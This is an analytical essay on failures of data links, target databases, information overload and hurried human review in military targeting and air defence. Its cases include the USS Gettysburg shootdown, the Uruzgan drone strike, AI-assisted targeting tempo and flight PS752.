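By 2024 the US Navy had far more ways to exchange tracks, but several of them failed on the cruiser USS Gettysburg. The ship was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December, Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was approaching the carrier to land. Both crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later the pilot of a second Super Hornet saw another missile turn towards him. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind his jet.

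The Navy published its investigation a year later, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length. The first crew saw the missile and initially assumed that Gettysburg was aiming at a Houthi weapon. They could not know that the cruiser had identified their jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

Gettysburg's crew had received a poor picture that night from almost every source, though the sources were meant to be separate. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. IFF had several intermittent faults, so the display sometimes showed old replies, showed no Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with tracks from CEC, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

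The sailors on duty also didn't know that IFF wasn't working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, and that the returning jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts. To a sailor who believed IFF was working, the missing replies would suggest that the aircraft were not friendly, even though the fault made those missing replies almost meaningless. Earlier watches had noticed the problems, but crew members had not properly reported them up the chain of command.

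People elsewhere in the strike group knew that jets were coming back, but the cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning that night's air attack. The cruiser and the carrier gave the aircrews conflicting information. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw what was happening too late for the call to prevent the loss.

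*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval intelligence blog Station HYPO, claims that an operator on Gettysburg, the captain's own ship, recognised the jet from its radar emissions. It says the operator apparently reported this by pressing a button, but that the report got stuck in the computer system and nobody called it out. The commentary also claims that CEC was down altogether, whereas the passages that The War Zone quotes mention only that IFF didn't correlate with it.

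*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up to correct one another. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

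The summary leaves out the equipment faults described in the investigation. A senior officer told reporters that one of them, a problem in exchanging IFF data, affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting this and other faults in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, and has started 15 training initiatives. Neither new software nor better handovers would have been enough alone, because Link 16 had to be restored and the incoming shift had to be told about any fault.

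### The target database

Air defence crews need information that is seconds old. Planners of deliberate strikes use a much slower system, but it has similar gaps. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which for decades has been the main US store of intelligence on foreign forces and facilities. Many of the entries used to build American target folders come from it.

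MIDB dates from the 1980s, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that it could no longer meet demand. It couldn't hold everything that forces needed, had no information on areas such as space and cyberspace, and relied heavily on people to update records by hand. It also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, including the military's targeting tools. An outdated entry could therefore appear in many systems before someone corrected it by hand.

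DIA began developing MIDB's replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018. MARS is supposed to take in images, text and signals automatically and track military units as they move. DIA's director at first hoped for an initial version within three years, preferably two, according to Inside Defense. In October 2024 officials expected MARS to be fully operational about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave early 2026 as the target, after which DIA would retire MIDB. The Decoder's article, published after the February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, still describes the transition as years behind schedule.

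MIDB, the official target database, had old entries, and the Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to it, as The Decoder recounts. An analyst's 2019 note about changes at the Minab site was in a tool that was not connected to MIDB. Someone looking at the target entry would have seen an ordinary record of a naval facility, with no sign that a note was missing.

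GAO's list of risks for MARS covers all four levels of exchange. Some units in the field may not have enough bandwidth to use a web-based system. MARS has to work with hundreds of other systems, many of which need changes. The Joint Staff estimated that upgrading three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS would cost $155 million. Users disagreed about which data standards they needed, and DIA had not issued a data dictionary to define each field. Classification rules, which DIA didn't control, made it difficult to share new data with allies and between American agencies.

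GAO's only recommendation was a comprehensive plan for involving the people who would use the system and supply its data. Such a plan matters because engineers can't connect a database if they don't know that analysts use it. The recommendation dates from 2020, when MARS was still experimental, so the risks GAO identified then don't show how well MARS works now.

### Should everything be connected?

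These cases are an argument for connecting more systems. The AWACS was receiving the Black Hawks' replies, and an analyst had recorded the changes in Minab. Sharing this information better might have prevented both attacks without anyone gathering new intelligence. Some targeting experts hope software could also compare target entries with public sources such as Google Maps and send the discrepancies to a person.

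But a connected system also spreads mistakes. If one ship labels a jet as a missile and shares the track, every other ship may display a missile, and their agreement is no further evidence that the label is right. Mistakes could also spread through MARS, though more slowly. Only certain defence organisations could update a given kind of record in MIDB, whereas DIA intended to let anyone in defence intelligence add or change records in MARS. GAO found it unclear how DIA would check these changes promptly. MIDB's restriction keeps out some errors, but also corrections from people outside those organisations who know better.

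Merging databases can reduce the average number of errors but make it more likely that everyone is wrong at once. Suppose five headquarters keep separate databases, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular building, independently of the others. The average number of headquarters in error is 0.5, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.001%. Now suppose they merge their databases, and the extra information reduces the chance of error to 4%. The average falls to 0.2, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to 4% because they share the same entry. When that entry is wrong, there is no conflicting record to alert anyone to the error.

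Five separate records are useful as a check only if somebody compares them, which requires some connection between the databases, so their value as a check isn't a good argument for keeping them apart. It is also optimistic to assume that the records are independent. In Belgrade, every database that listed the Chinese embassy had its old address, so linking them would have changed nothing.

The better design connects the databases without letting one overwrite another. If one record says "naval facility" and another says "school", the software should show both, with their sources and dates, and hold the target until someone has resolved the conflict. That would keep most of the benefit of sharing and some of the protection that separate records give. It would also produce false alarms, since many conflicts will be spelling differences or old names, and staff who see hundreds of these may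 start to dismiss them. Air defence is harder because a crew may have only seconds to resolve a conflict, but even there a symbol marked "identity disputed" is more useful than one that shows only the latest identification received, with no sign of the dispute.

These shootdowns are a biased sample for judging the risks of integration. Investigators can point to a message that existed but didn't arrive. Tracing a strike to a wrong label that several systems copied from one another is much harder, particularly if nobody investigates. The cases are strong evidence that missing information kills people, but they can't be used to estimate how often shared errors do.

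### Planning for a broken link

Even well-connected forces lose their links, because equipment breaks, ships turn off radars and enemies jam radios. US forces commonly plan four channels in order: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A unit might use a data link first, then an encrypted voice radio, a satellite telephone and finally a visual signal. If the data link and the telephone depend on the same satellite, a single failure can disable both, so the plan has fewer real backups than it lists. The plan must also specify when to switch. Otherwise one headquarters may call on the radio while the other is still waiting for the data link to recover.

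Some fallbacks identify aircraft without any message. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, in which friendly aircraft fly home along an agreed route. A battery with no working IFF can then recognise them by their position. But a damaged aircraft may not be able to stay in the corridor, and an enemy who learns the route can use it too.

After the 1994 shootdown, commanders in northern Iraq combined several such measures. They put the helicopters' flight times in the daily orders and gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters. Every aircraft had to confirm by voice that its Mode IV worked before entering the zone, so crews would discover a fault before it put them in danger. Ground crews also painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. The stripes didn't depend on the radios or IFF, but they could help only a pilot close enough to see them.

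A unit with little bandwidth may have to work from a local copy of the target data, which starts to go out of date as soon as the connection drops. The copy should show when it was last updated, and someone with a working connection should check the target's entry before an attack. When GAO reviewed MARS in 2020, DIA did not yet have a plan for users with too little bandwidth, though officials were looking for one.

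A voice channel is a good backup only if people use it and listen to it. The cease-fire calls to Gettysburg had no effect. If the blog is right, the operator with the stuck report could have shouted across the room. Crews can practise relying on voice by switching off the data link during an exercise and seeing whether warnings still get through. They should do this with the ships and aircraft they will fight alongside, which Gettysburg had little chance to do.

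Commanders also have to decide in advance what a crew may do when its links are down. A missile could sink a ship whose crew has to hold fire until somebody answers. In northern Iraq, the same rule would have carried very little risk. The officer directing that day's mission told GAO that the F-15s had time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel, and return before the helicopters could have left the no-fly zone.

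## When there is too much to look at

When all the links work, an operator can have the opposite problem: more intelligence than anyone can read. Shanker and Richtel (2011) report in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* that the intelligence gathered by US drones and other surveillance technology rose by 1,600% between September 2001 and early 2011. They describe a lieutenant at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia who watched ten screens for 12 hours a day and followed up to 30 chats, often with a telephone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other.

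The Air Force's surveillance network reviewed about 1,000 hours of video a day. Covering it all once would take 84 people on 12-hour shifts if each were assigned one feed, but only nine if each were assigned ten. Both arrangements would count as full coverage on a staffing chart, but with nine people, most of the video would play while nobody was looking at it.

### How attention runs out

Imagine an analyst who cycles through ten screens, looking at each for six seconds, so that each comes up once a minute. If a child is visible on one screen for ten seconds, the chance that the analyst looks at it during that time is 16 in 60, or about 27%. If reading and answering chat messages adds 30 seconds to each round, the chance falls to 16 in 90, or about 18%. Real analysts vary the order and spend longer on whatever seems interesting, which helps only if they are right about what is interesting.

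Michael Barnes, a psychologist at the Army Research Lab, told Shanker and Richtel that soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them. Shanker and Richtel give no figures for these tests. Researchers at George Mason University recorded volunteers' brain waves during a drone-control simulation. As the number of drones and instructions grew, they found sharp spikes in theta activity, which they usually take as a sign of extreme overload. The recordings measured the volunteers' strain, not the quality of their decisions.

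Watching for something that seldom happens is difficult even with a single screen. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

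Rarity also makes people miss targets, even when they haven't been watching for long. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

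More information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, most of them psychologists or psychology students, a man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their accuracy went from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The judges seem to have formed a view early and fitted the later instalments to it. A drone crew that watches a convoy for hours receives its evidence in much the same way, although the judges were not soldiers under fire.

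### A detector for rare targets

Software can do the searching instead, but rare targets cause problems for it too. Suppose a set of images contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector that finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects will produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right. As with the label "hostile, 92%", most of the alerts are wrong because there are so many harmless objects.

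Such a detector normally scores each object and raises an alert if the score is above an adjustable threshold. The results below assume that the scores of targets and of other objects follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| Original | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
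| Lower | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold finds seven more targets and adds 990 false alerts, or about 140 for each extra target. At a minute per alert, reviewing every alert takes just under three hours at the higher threshold, nearly ten at the original one and more than 26 at the lower one.

A lower threshold suits a warning system whose alerts only prompt someone to look, provided there are enough people to do so, but it is a bad way to draw up a list of targets to attack. At the original setting, an operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right 85% of the time, and one who has learned this from experience may start doing so. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better sensor, a better model or a second source of information.

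### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three vehicles carried more than 30 civilians through the mountains of central Afghanistan. The passengers included students, shopkeepers, and families visiting relatives. US Special Forces and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, waiting until daylight to search it. They had intercepted radio talk of Taliban fighters gathering to attack them.

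A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video. The ground commander, an Army captain in Khod, couldn't see the vehicles and relied on aircrews' reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

An observation had to pass through several people to reach the air controller in Khod. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst in Florida watched the video while another typed conclusions, which the screeners sent by chat to the mission coordinator in Nevada. The coordinator read the messages to the pilot, who radioed the air controller. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the woman in charge of the analysts was a civilian contractor, which surprised the Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale.

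The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the night from McHale's files in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. His account shows how the report of children changed on its way through this chain:

| Time | Sender and receiver | Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.36 a.m. | Screeners to drone crew | At least one child near a vehicle |
| 5.38 a.m. | Screeners to drone crew | Two children at the vehicle |
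| 5.38 a.m. | Pilot to air controller | "Two possible children" |
| After 7.30 a.m. | Pilot to air controller | Two possible children, in their "early teens" |
| Soon afterwards | Pilot to air controller | "Only one adolescent" |

The drone crew disliked the first report of children. In the transcript that Harper's printed as *Baby Boomers* (2017), the camera operator doubts that children would be out at that hour and demands a still image. The pilot asks why the screeners are so quick to report children but not a rifle. The pilot later told investigators that the crew said "possible" when they were unsure of a screener's call. This was honest, but the controller had no way of knowing that the doubt was the crew's and not the screeners'. An intelligence sergeant later maintained that all such reports had been "possible" ones, but the screeners' messages he read into the record did not contain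 the word.

Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) quotes the controller asking whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The crew answered without consulting the screeners. The screeners agreed and then reduced the number to one adolescent, so the crew did not cause all of the change. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The helicopter crews who carried out the attack were told only of at least three weapons and 21 "military-age males", according to a published account reproduced in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015). General Robert Otto, who led the Air Force's investigation, concluded that the Predator crew's faulty communications had let adolescents be "transformed into military aged males" (quoted in Type Investigations, 2013).

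Another warning never reached Khod. After two F-15s flew over, the vehicles turned west. At about 7.10 a.m. the lead screener wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area. She then added that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", meaning too far from friendly troops to be moving round to attack from the side. The mission coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and the crew did not pass on the screener's assessment.

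Otto defended the pilot for reporting where the vehicles were and which way they were going, and leaving the ground commander, who had other information, to decide what the movement meant. That is a reasonable division of work, but the commander had no sign that an analyst disagreed with him, and the analyst didn't know that her message had got no further than Nevada.

The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the troops when the crew first saw them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. The commander believed they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots thought it would take about three hours. A colonel at Bagram, who had the drone video on his wall, was convinced the vehicles were still getting closer. He had missed the small symbol in the corner of the picture that showed their direction.

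At the command post in Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and usually followed eight to ten operations at once. More experienced staff arrived in the morning. A military lawyer looked at the video shortly after 8 a.m. and saw no sign of hostile intent, though he later testified inconsistently about whether the vehicles were an imminent threat. The staff decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the commander in Khod did not know about this plan. McHale's investigation described him as "overly tasked". His troops were searching the village and had detained 70 men for questioning, and he was also following radio intercepts and reports from his checkpoints.

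At 8.43 a.m. the air controller cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack. They fired missiles and rockets, and stopped when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing that suggested women and children. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Its summary attributes the strike to inaccurate reporting by the drone crew and to the command posts' failure to analyse the situation. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered standard terminology for stressful operations.

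Officials later told Shanker and Richtel that information overload was an underlying cause of the deaths, because the drone crew had to follow video and dozens of chat and radio exchanges at once. One senior officer believed that slowing down would have prevented the deaths.

Overload explains the mistakes in Afghanistan better than those in Nevada. The commander and the command posts in Afghanistan had too much to follow and missed things that somebody else knew. The drone crew in Nevada noticed the chat messages about children, read them aloud and disputed them.

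Early closure, or settling on a conclusion too soon, probably explains more of what the crew did. They took cold spots on the men's chests in the infrared image as a sign of hidden weapons, and a stop for dawn prayers as preparation for an attack. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles. The direction of travel is no evidence of hostile intent if driving towards the troops counts as an approach and driving away counts as a flanking move. One of the Florida analysts told McHale that the crew's desire to attack had affected their judgement. But the lead screener also found the prayers suspicious, because she too had learned in training that fighters prayed before an attack.

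### Software that chooses what people see

One response to overload is to limit who can comment during missions. A Marine battalion in Afghanistan revised its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from distant analysts, the Press Herald reported. This reduces the number of messages, but in Uruzgan the comments from distant analysts were the best information anyone had.

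The other response is to have software select the material. The Air Force was already planning this in 2010. *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones* describes a $500 million computer system that would send automatic alerts with highlight clips, alongside 2,500 additional analysts. Military Times presents the Maven Smart System as a more recent answer to the problem. In Business Insider's *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data*, Army leaders argue that there will never be enough people to process all the data. The article describes a system, then still in beta testing, that troops tried out during an exercise in Europe.

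The case for filtering is strong when nobody would otherwise look at the material. An analyst with ten screens already leaves most of the video unwatched, while software applies the same test to every frame and doesn't tire after half an hour. Filtering also makes targets less rare for the people who review the alerts. If a person searching all 10,000 objects misses 30% of the targets, as Wolfe's volunteers did when one image in 100 contained a tool, they find 70 of the 100. The detector passes on 90 targets among 585 alerts. If the reviewer misses 16% of those targets, as the volunteers did when one image in ten contained a tool, the two together find about 76, and the person looks at a seventeenth of the material. These rates come from a laboratory, and the targets that remain after filtering may be the hardest, so the figures shouldn't be read as field results. They do show how a detector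 whose alerts are mostly false can still help.

Soldiers may notice the benefit too. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* quotes a squad leader who tested a small drone with automatic target recognition and called it "a game changer" for people who have trouble finding targets. He was well placed to judge the targets it showed him, but much less able to judge how many it had missed.

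That is the main drawback of filtering. In the example, the software discards 9,415 objects, including ten real targets. Somebody who checks 100 of the discarded objects at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 2,400, a quarter of the discarded objects, which would cancel most of the work saved by filtering.

The missed targets are also unlikely to be random. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. If soldiers see only what the software finds, they may conclude that an area is empty when the enemy is well hidden.

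A filter can leave out civilians in the same way, even when it works as designed. If its designers set it to report weapons and adult men, it will report three rifles and 21 men but not the child, which is roughly what happened when the helicopter crews were briefed. A person watching the original video may notice something nobody asked for, such as bright clothing, but software can report it only if someone has designed it to.

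### Showing doubt and omissions

Better displays can correct some of this. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator with a decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Half of them saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence. They had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. The pilots could also feel how the simulator handled, which gave them evidence independent of the aid, but a commander looking at a symbol for a distant convoy usually has no comparable evidence.

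A confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the system is right. In 2021, according to Military Times, an experimental Air Force targeting tool gave its confidence as 90% when it was about 25% accurate in real conditions. Displaying that figure prominently would have made matters worse. Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data a system has. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin, where thousands of tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time but not how the next one will land. A display can make this uncertainty visible by showing two or three possible routes for a convoy instead of a single prediction.

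Omissions are harder to show than doubt, because the software has no record of an object it never detected. But it can show which areas the sensors didn't cover, how many objects it left out and which rule excluded them. If the display states that it is showing only weapons and vehicles, a commander at least knows to ask about people. Analysts can also check a sample of the discarded objects that scored just below the threshold, where missed targets are more likely than in a random sample. Neither method finds a well-camouflaged launcher with a very low score. Testers can check for such misses by hiding known targets in the data and counting how many the software shows, much as airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags.

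Giving everyone the unfiltered material is not a good alternative. Dubaz (2016), an Army captain who served in Afghanistan, argues that the abundance of data produced a "flawed sense of understanding" because nearly every level of command analysed the same databases with its own slant. The colonel at Bagram got the direction wrong despite having the live video. He would have learned more from a line of text such as "15 km from Khod, distance increasing" than he did from the video.

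The ground commander in Uruzgan needed even less information. The screeners' original words about the children could have stayed next to the pilot's version, and their message that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking could have stayed open until the commander acknowledged it. He had no access to the chat, so the pilot would have had to read these messages to him. Requiring acknowledgement works only for a few kinds of message, such as reports of children or disagreement about what a target is doing. If every message requires it, a busy commander will soon acknowledge them all without reading them.

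## How speed reduces the time for checking

Every check described so far takes somebody's time, and a staff has a limited supply of it. The average review time per target is:

reviewers × hours ÷ targets

Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts for three days have 360 hours in total, or about 22 minutes for each target on a list of 1,000. That is enough time to open the folder, find the date of the newest image and look for anything odd, but probably not enough to order a new image and wait for it. If two people have to review every target, each has about 11 minutes per target. Meals and handovers reduce this further.

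Software that prepares targets faster gives operators longer to check each one only if they don't use the saved time to produce more targets. Suppose ten people spend 40 minutes preparing each target and 20 minutes checking it, so they finish 360 targets in three days. If software cuts the preparation to four minutes, they can check each of the 360 targets for 56 minutes, or they can keep the 20-minute check and finish 900 targets. If 2% of the targets that pass the 20-minute check are wrong, the list of 900 contains 18 errors, compared with about seven in the original 360, even though each target is checked just as carefully as before.

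Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces use AI systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible.

### Why a busy staff shortens its checks

Targets that turn up during operations don't arrive at even intervals, so a staff can fall behind even when it has enough reviewers on average. Suppose a review cell can check ten targets an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average time in hours between a target's arrival and the end of its check is:

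1 ÷ (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

With five arrivals an hour, the average delay is 12 minutes. With nine it is one hour, and with 9.9 it is ten hours. At 9.9 the cell is busy 99% of the time, so it has almost no time to catch up after several targets arrive together. These are long-run averages, so a newly opened cell wouldn't see ten-hour delays on its first day. The model fits dynamic targets better than a list that planners finished before the war.

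The same formula shows why reviewers are tempted to hurry. If they spend five minutes on each target instead of six, their capacity rises to 12 an hour, and at 9.9 arrivals an hour the average time falls from ten hours to less than half an hour. Nobody has to order them to do this. They can see the backlog disappear, but may never find out what they would have noticed in the sixth minute. Adding a fifth more reviewers would reduce the backlog about as much, if the headquarters has them.

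### What a reviewer gives up by deciding early

Psychologists often model a quick decision as an accumulation of evidence. In a simple version, a reviewer takes repeated glimpses of a building that is either military or civilian, and each glimpse points to the right answer 60% of the time. The reviewer decides once one answer is ahead by k glimpses. The chance of a wrong decision is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5ᵏ), where 1.5 is the ratio of 60% to 40%.

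| Lead required | Average number of glimpses | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 4 | 13 | 16% |
| 6 | 25 | 8% |
| 8 | 37 | 4% |

Under a deadline, the reviewer has to settle for a smaller lead. Stopping after about 13 glimpses instead of 25 doubles the error rate.

A recommendation on the screen can work like a head start. Suppose the software has labelled a civilian building "military", and the reviewer counts the label as one glimpse in favour of that answer. If the reviewer requires a lead of six, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 8% to about 12%. If the reviewer is in a hurry and requires a lead of only two, it rises from 31% to 58%. A correct label also helps a hurried reviewer more, so the result depends more on the software when people have less time.

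In the model, each glimpse adds new evidence. Reading the same outdated folder for an hour adds none, and in Kabul, the strike cell watched eight hours of video and still reached the wrong conclusion. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to look at other evidence.

### Experiments with deadlines

It is less clear whether people rely more on software when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, notes that theory predicts this but experimental results are mixed.

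In a 2008 study by Stephen Rice and colleagues, volunteers searched aerial images for a target with an automated aid, either with or without a tight deadline. Those with the deadline followed the aid more, and this improved their results, because a good aid can be more accurate than a person's rushed search.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey got a different result in 2022 with X-ray images of luggage. Their volunteers had either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each image. Some worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the volunteers inspected the image, and the shorter time worsened performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter time harmed only the performance of those without an aid. In most conditions, people with an aid still did worse than the aid would have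 done alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reliance can fall under time pressure.

In their own experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time seeing an AI system's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. This happened no more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight.

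The results may differ partly because a percentage can be slightly wrong, whereas a choice between "school" and "barracks" is either right or wrong. The aid's accuracy may also matter, since it is sensible to follow a good aid more closely under pressure. None of these experiments used real targets, but the luggage result suggests having reviewers write down their own answer before the software shows its recommendation, as a simple precaution.

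### Who stands behind the tempo figures

The best-known claim about speed concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System before the war with Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats a figure that Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University published in 2024. With 20 people, the corps performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000. It also cut targeting time by a factor of 100. The paper gives no error rate for either group, so the comparison does not show whether the smaller team caught as many mistakes.

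The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to O'Connor, who names no source for the number. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In May the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks".

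Officials describe the gain in speed differently. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, claims that the tools compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also credits them with reducing the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that information now reaches senior commanders in minutes. These statements can all be true if they refer to different steps, but none gives the time a person spent checking a target.

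The tempo alone doesn't prove that the checks were hasty. 5,500 targets in 12 days is about 460 a day. Checking each one once for 22 minutes would take about 14 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, which a large armed force could supply. According to the Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the United States was sending in more analysts to vet targets.

Commanders are much harder to add. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves targets. If one commander approved 460 in a 12-hour day, that commander would have about 94 seconds for each. Commanders can also delegate or approve a whole list at once, and may then spend no time on individual targets.

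Most of the targets on the first day came from lists that staffs had prepared in advance. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. At 3,000 hours for 3,000 sites, that would be one hour each, including the time spent finding them. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. That possibility matters for the strike in Minab.

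### The claim about 20 seconds

The most widely quoted figure for review time is about 20 seconds. It comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that officers often spent that long on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. They also said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army had found it was wrong in about 10% of cases.

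If each check took exactly 20 seconds, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. At 22 minutes per name, the same list would take more than 1,100 shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking whether each person was a man would have found very few of them.

The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds is probably incorrect. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post report by Elizabeth Dwoskin and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

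That is a different explanation of why the wrong people might end up on the list, but it doesn't settle how long the officers spent on each name. A low threshold affects how many names the system passes on, but reviewers could still have checked them quickly or slowly. Six officers' accounts also cannot establish the practice of a whole army. The 20-second figure is best treated as what some officers said they did at one stage of the war, which the army disputes.

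### Flight PS752, January 2020

Air defence crews can have even less time. On the morning of 8 January 2020, Iranian forces near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, which had just taken off, and killed all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran expected retaliation but had left its airspace open.

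Iran denied responsibility for three days. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards then said that an operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, had been unable to reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

Iran's accident investigators gave a fuller account in their final report in 2021. The crew had not realigned the missile unit properly after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit but appeared to be approaching from the southwest. The operator reported it, but his message never reached the coordination centre. He fired less than a minute after noticing the aircraft, without the permission the procedure required.

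Canada, which lost 85 citizens and permanent residents, published its own review in June 2021. The Canadian team had no access to the crash site or the Iranian witnesses and worked from intelligence and public material. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, and thought the operator had probably acted on his own. But it blamed senior Iranian officials for the conditions that made the mistake possible, including the open airspace and poor control over the missile units. It also criticised Iran for blaming a few low-ranking men. A month earlier, an Ontario court had concluded that the attack was deliberate, in a case Iran did not contest.

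If the Iranian account is right, the ten seconds explain less than Hajizadeh implied. The procedure already told the operator to hold his fire if the radio link failed. Checking the alignment after the move would have taken a few minutes, at a time when nobody was under attack. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning, so another departure was much more likely than a cruise missile. A live feed of departures would have helped the crew more than the timetable, because PS752 took off almost an hour late.

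### The case for speed

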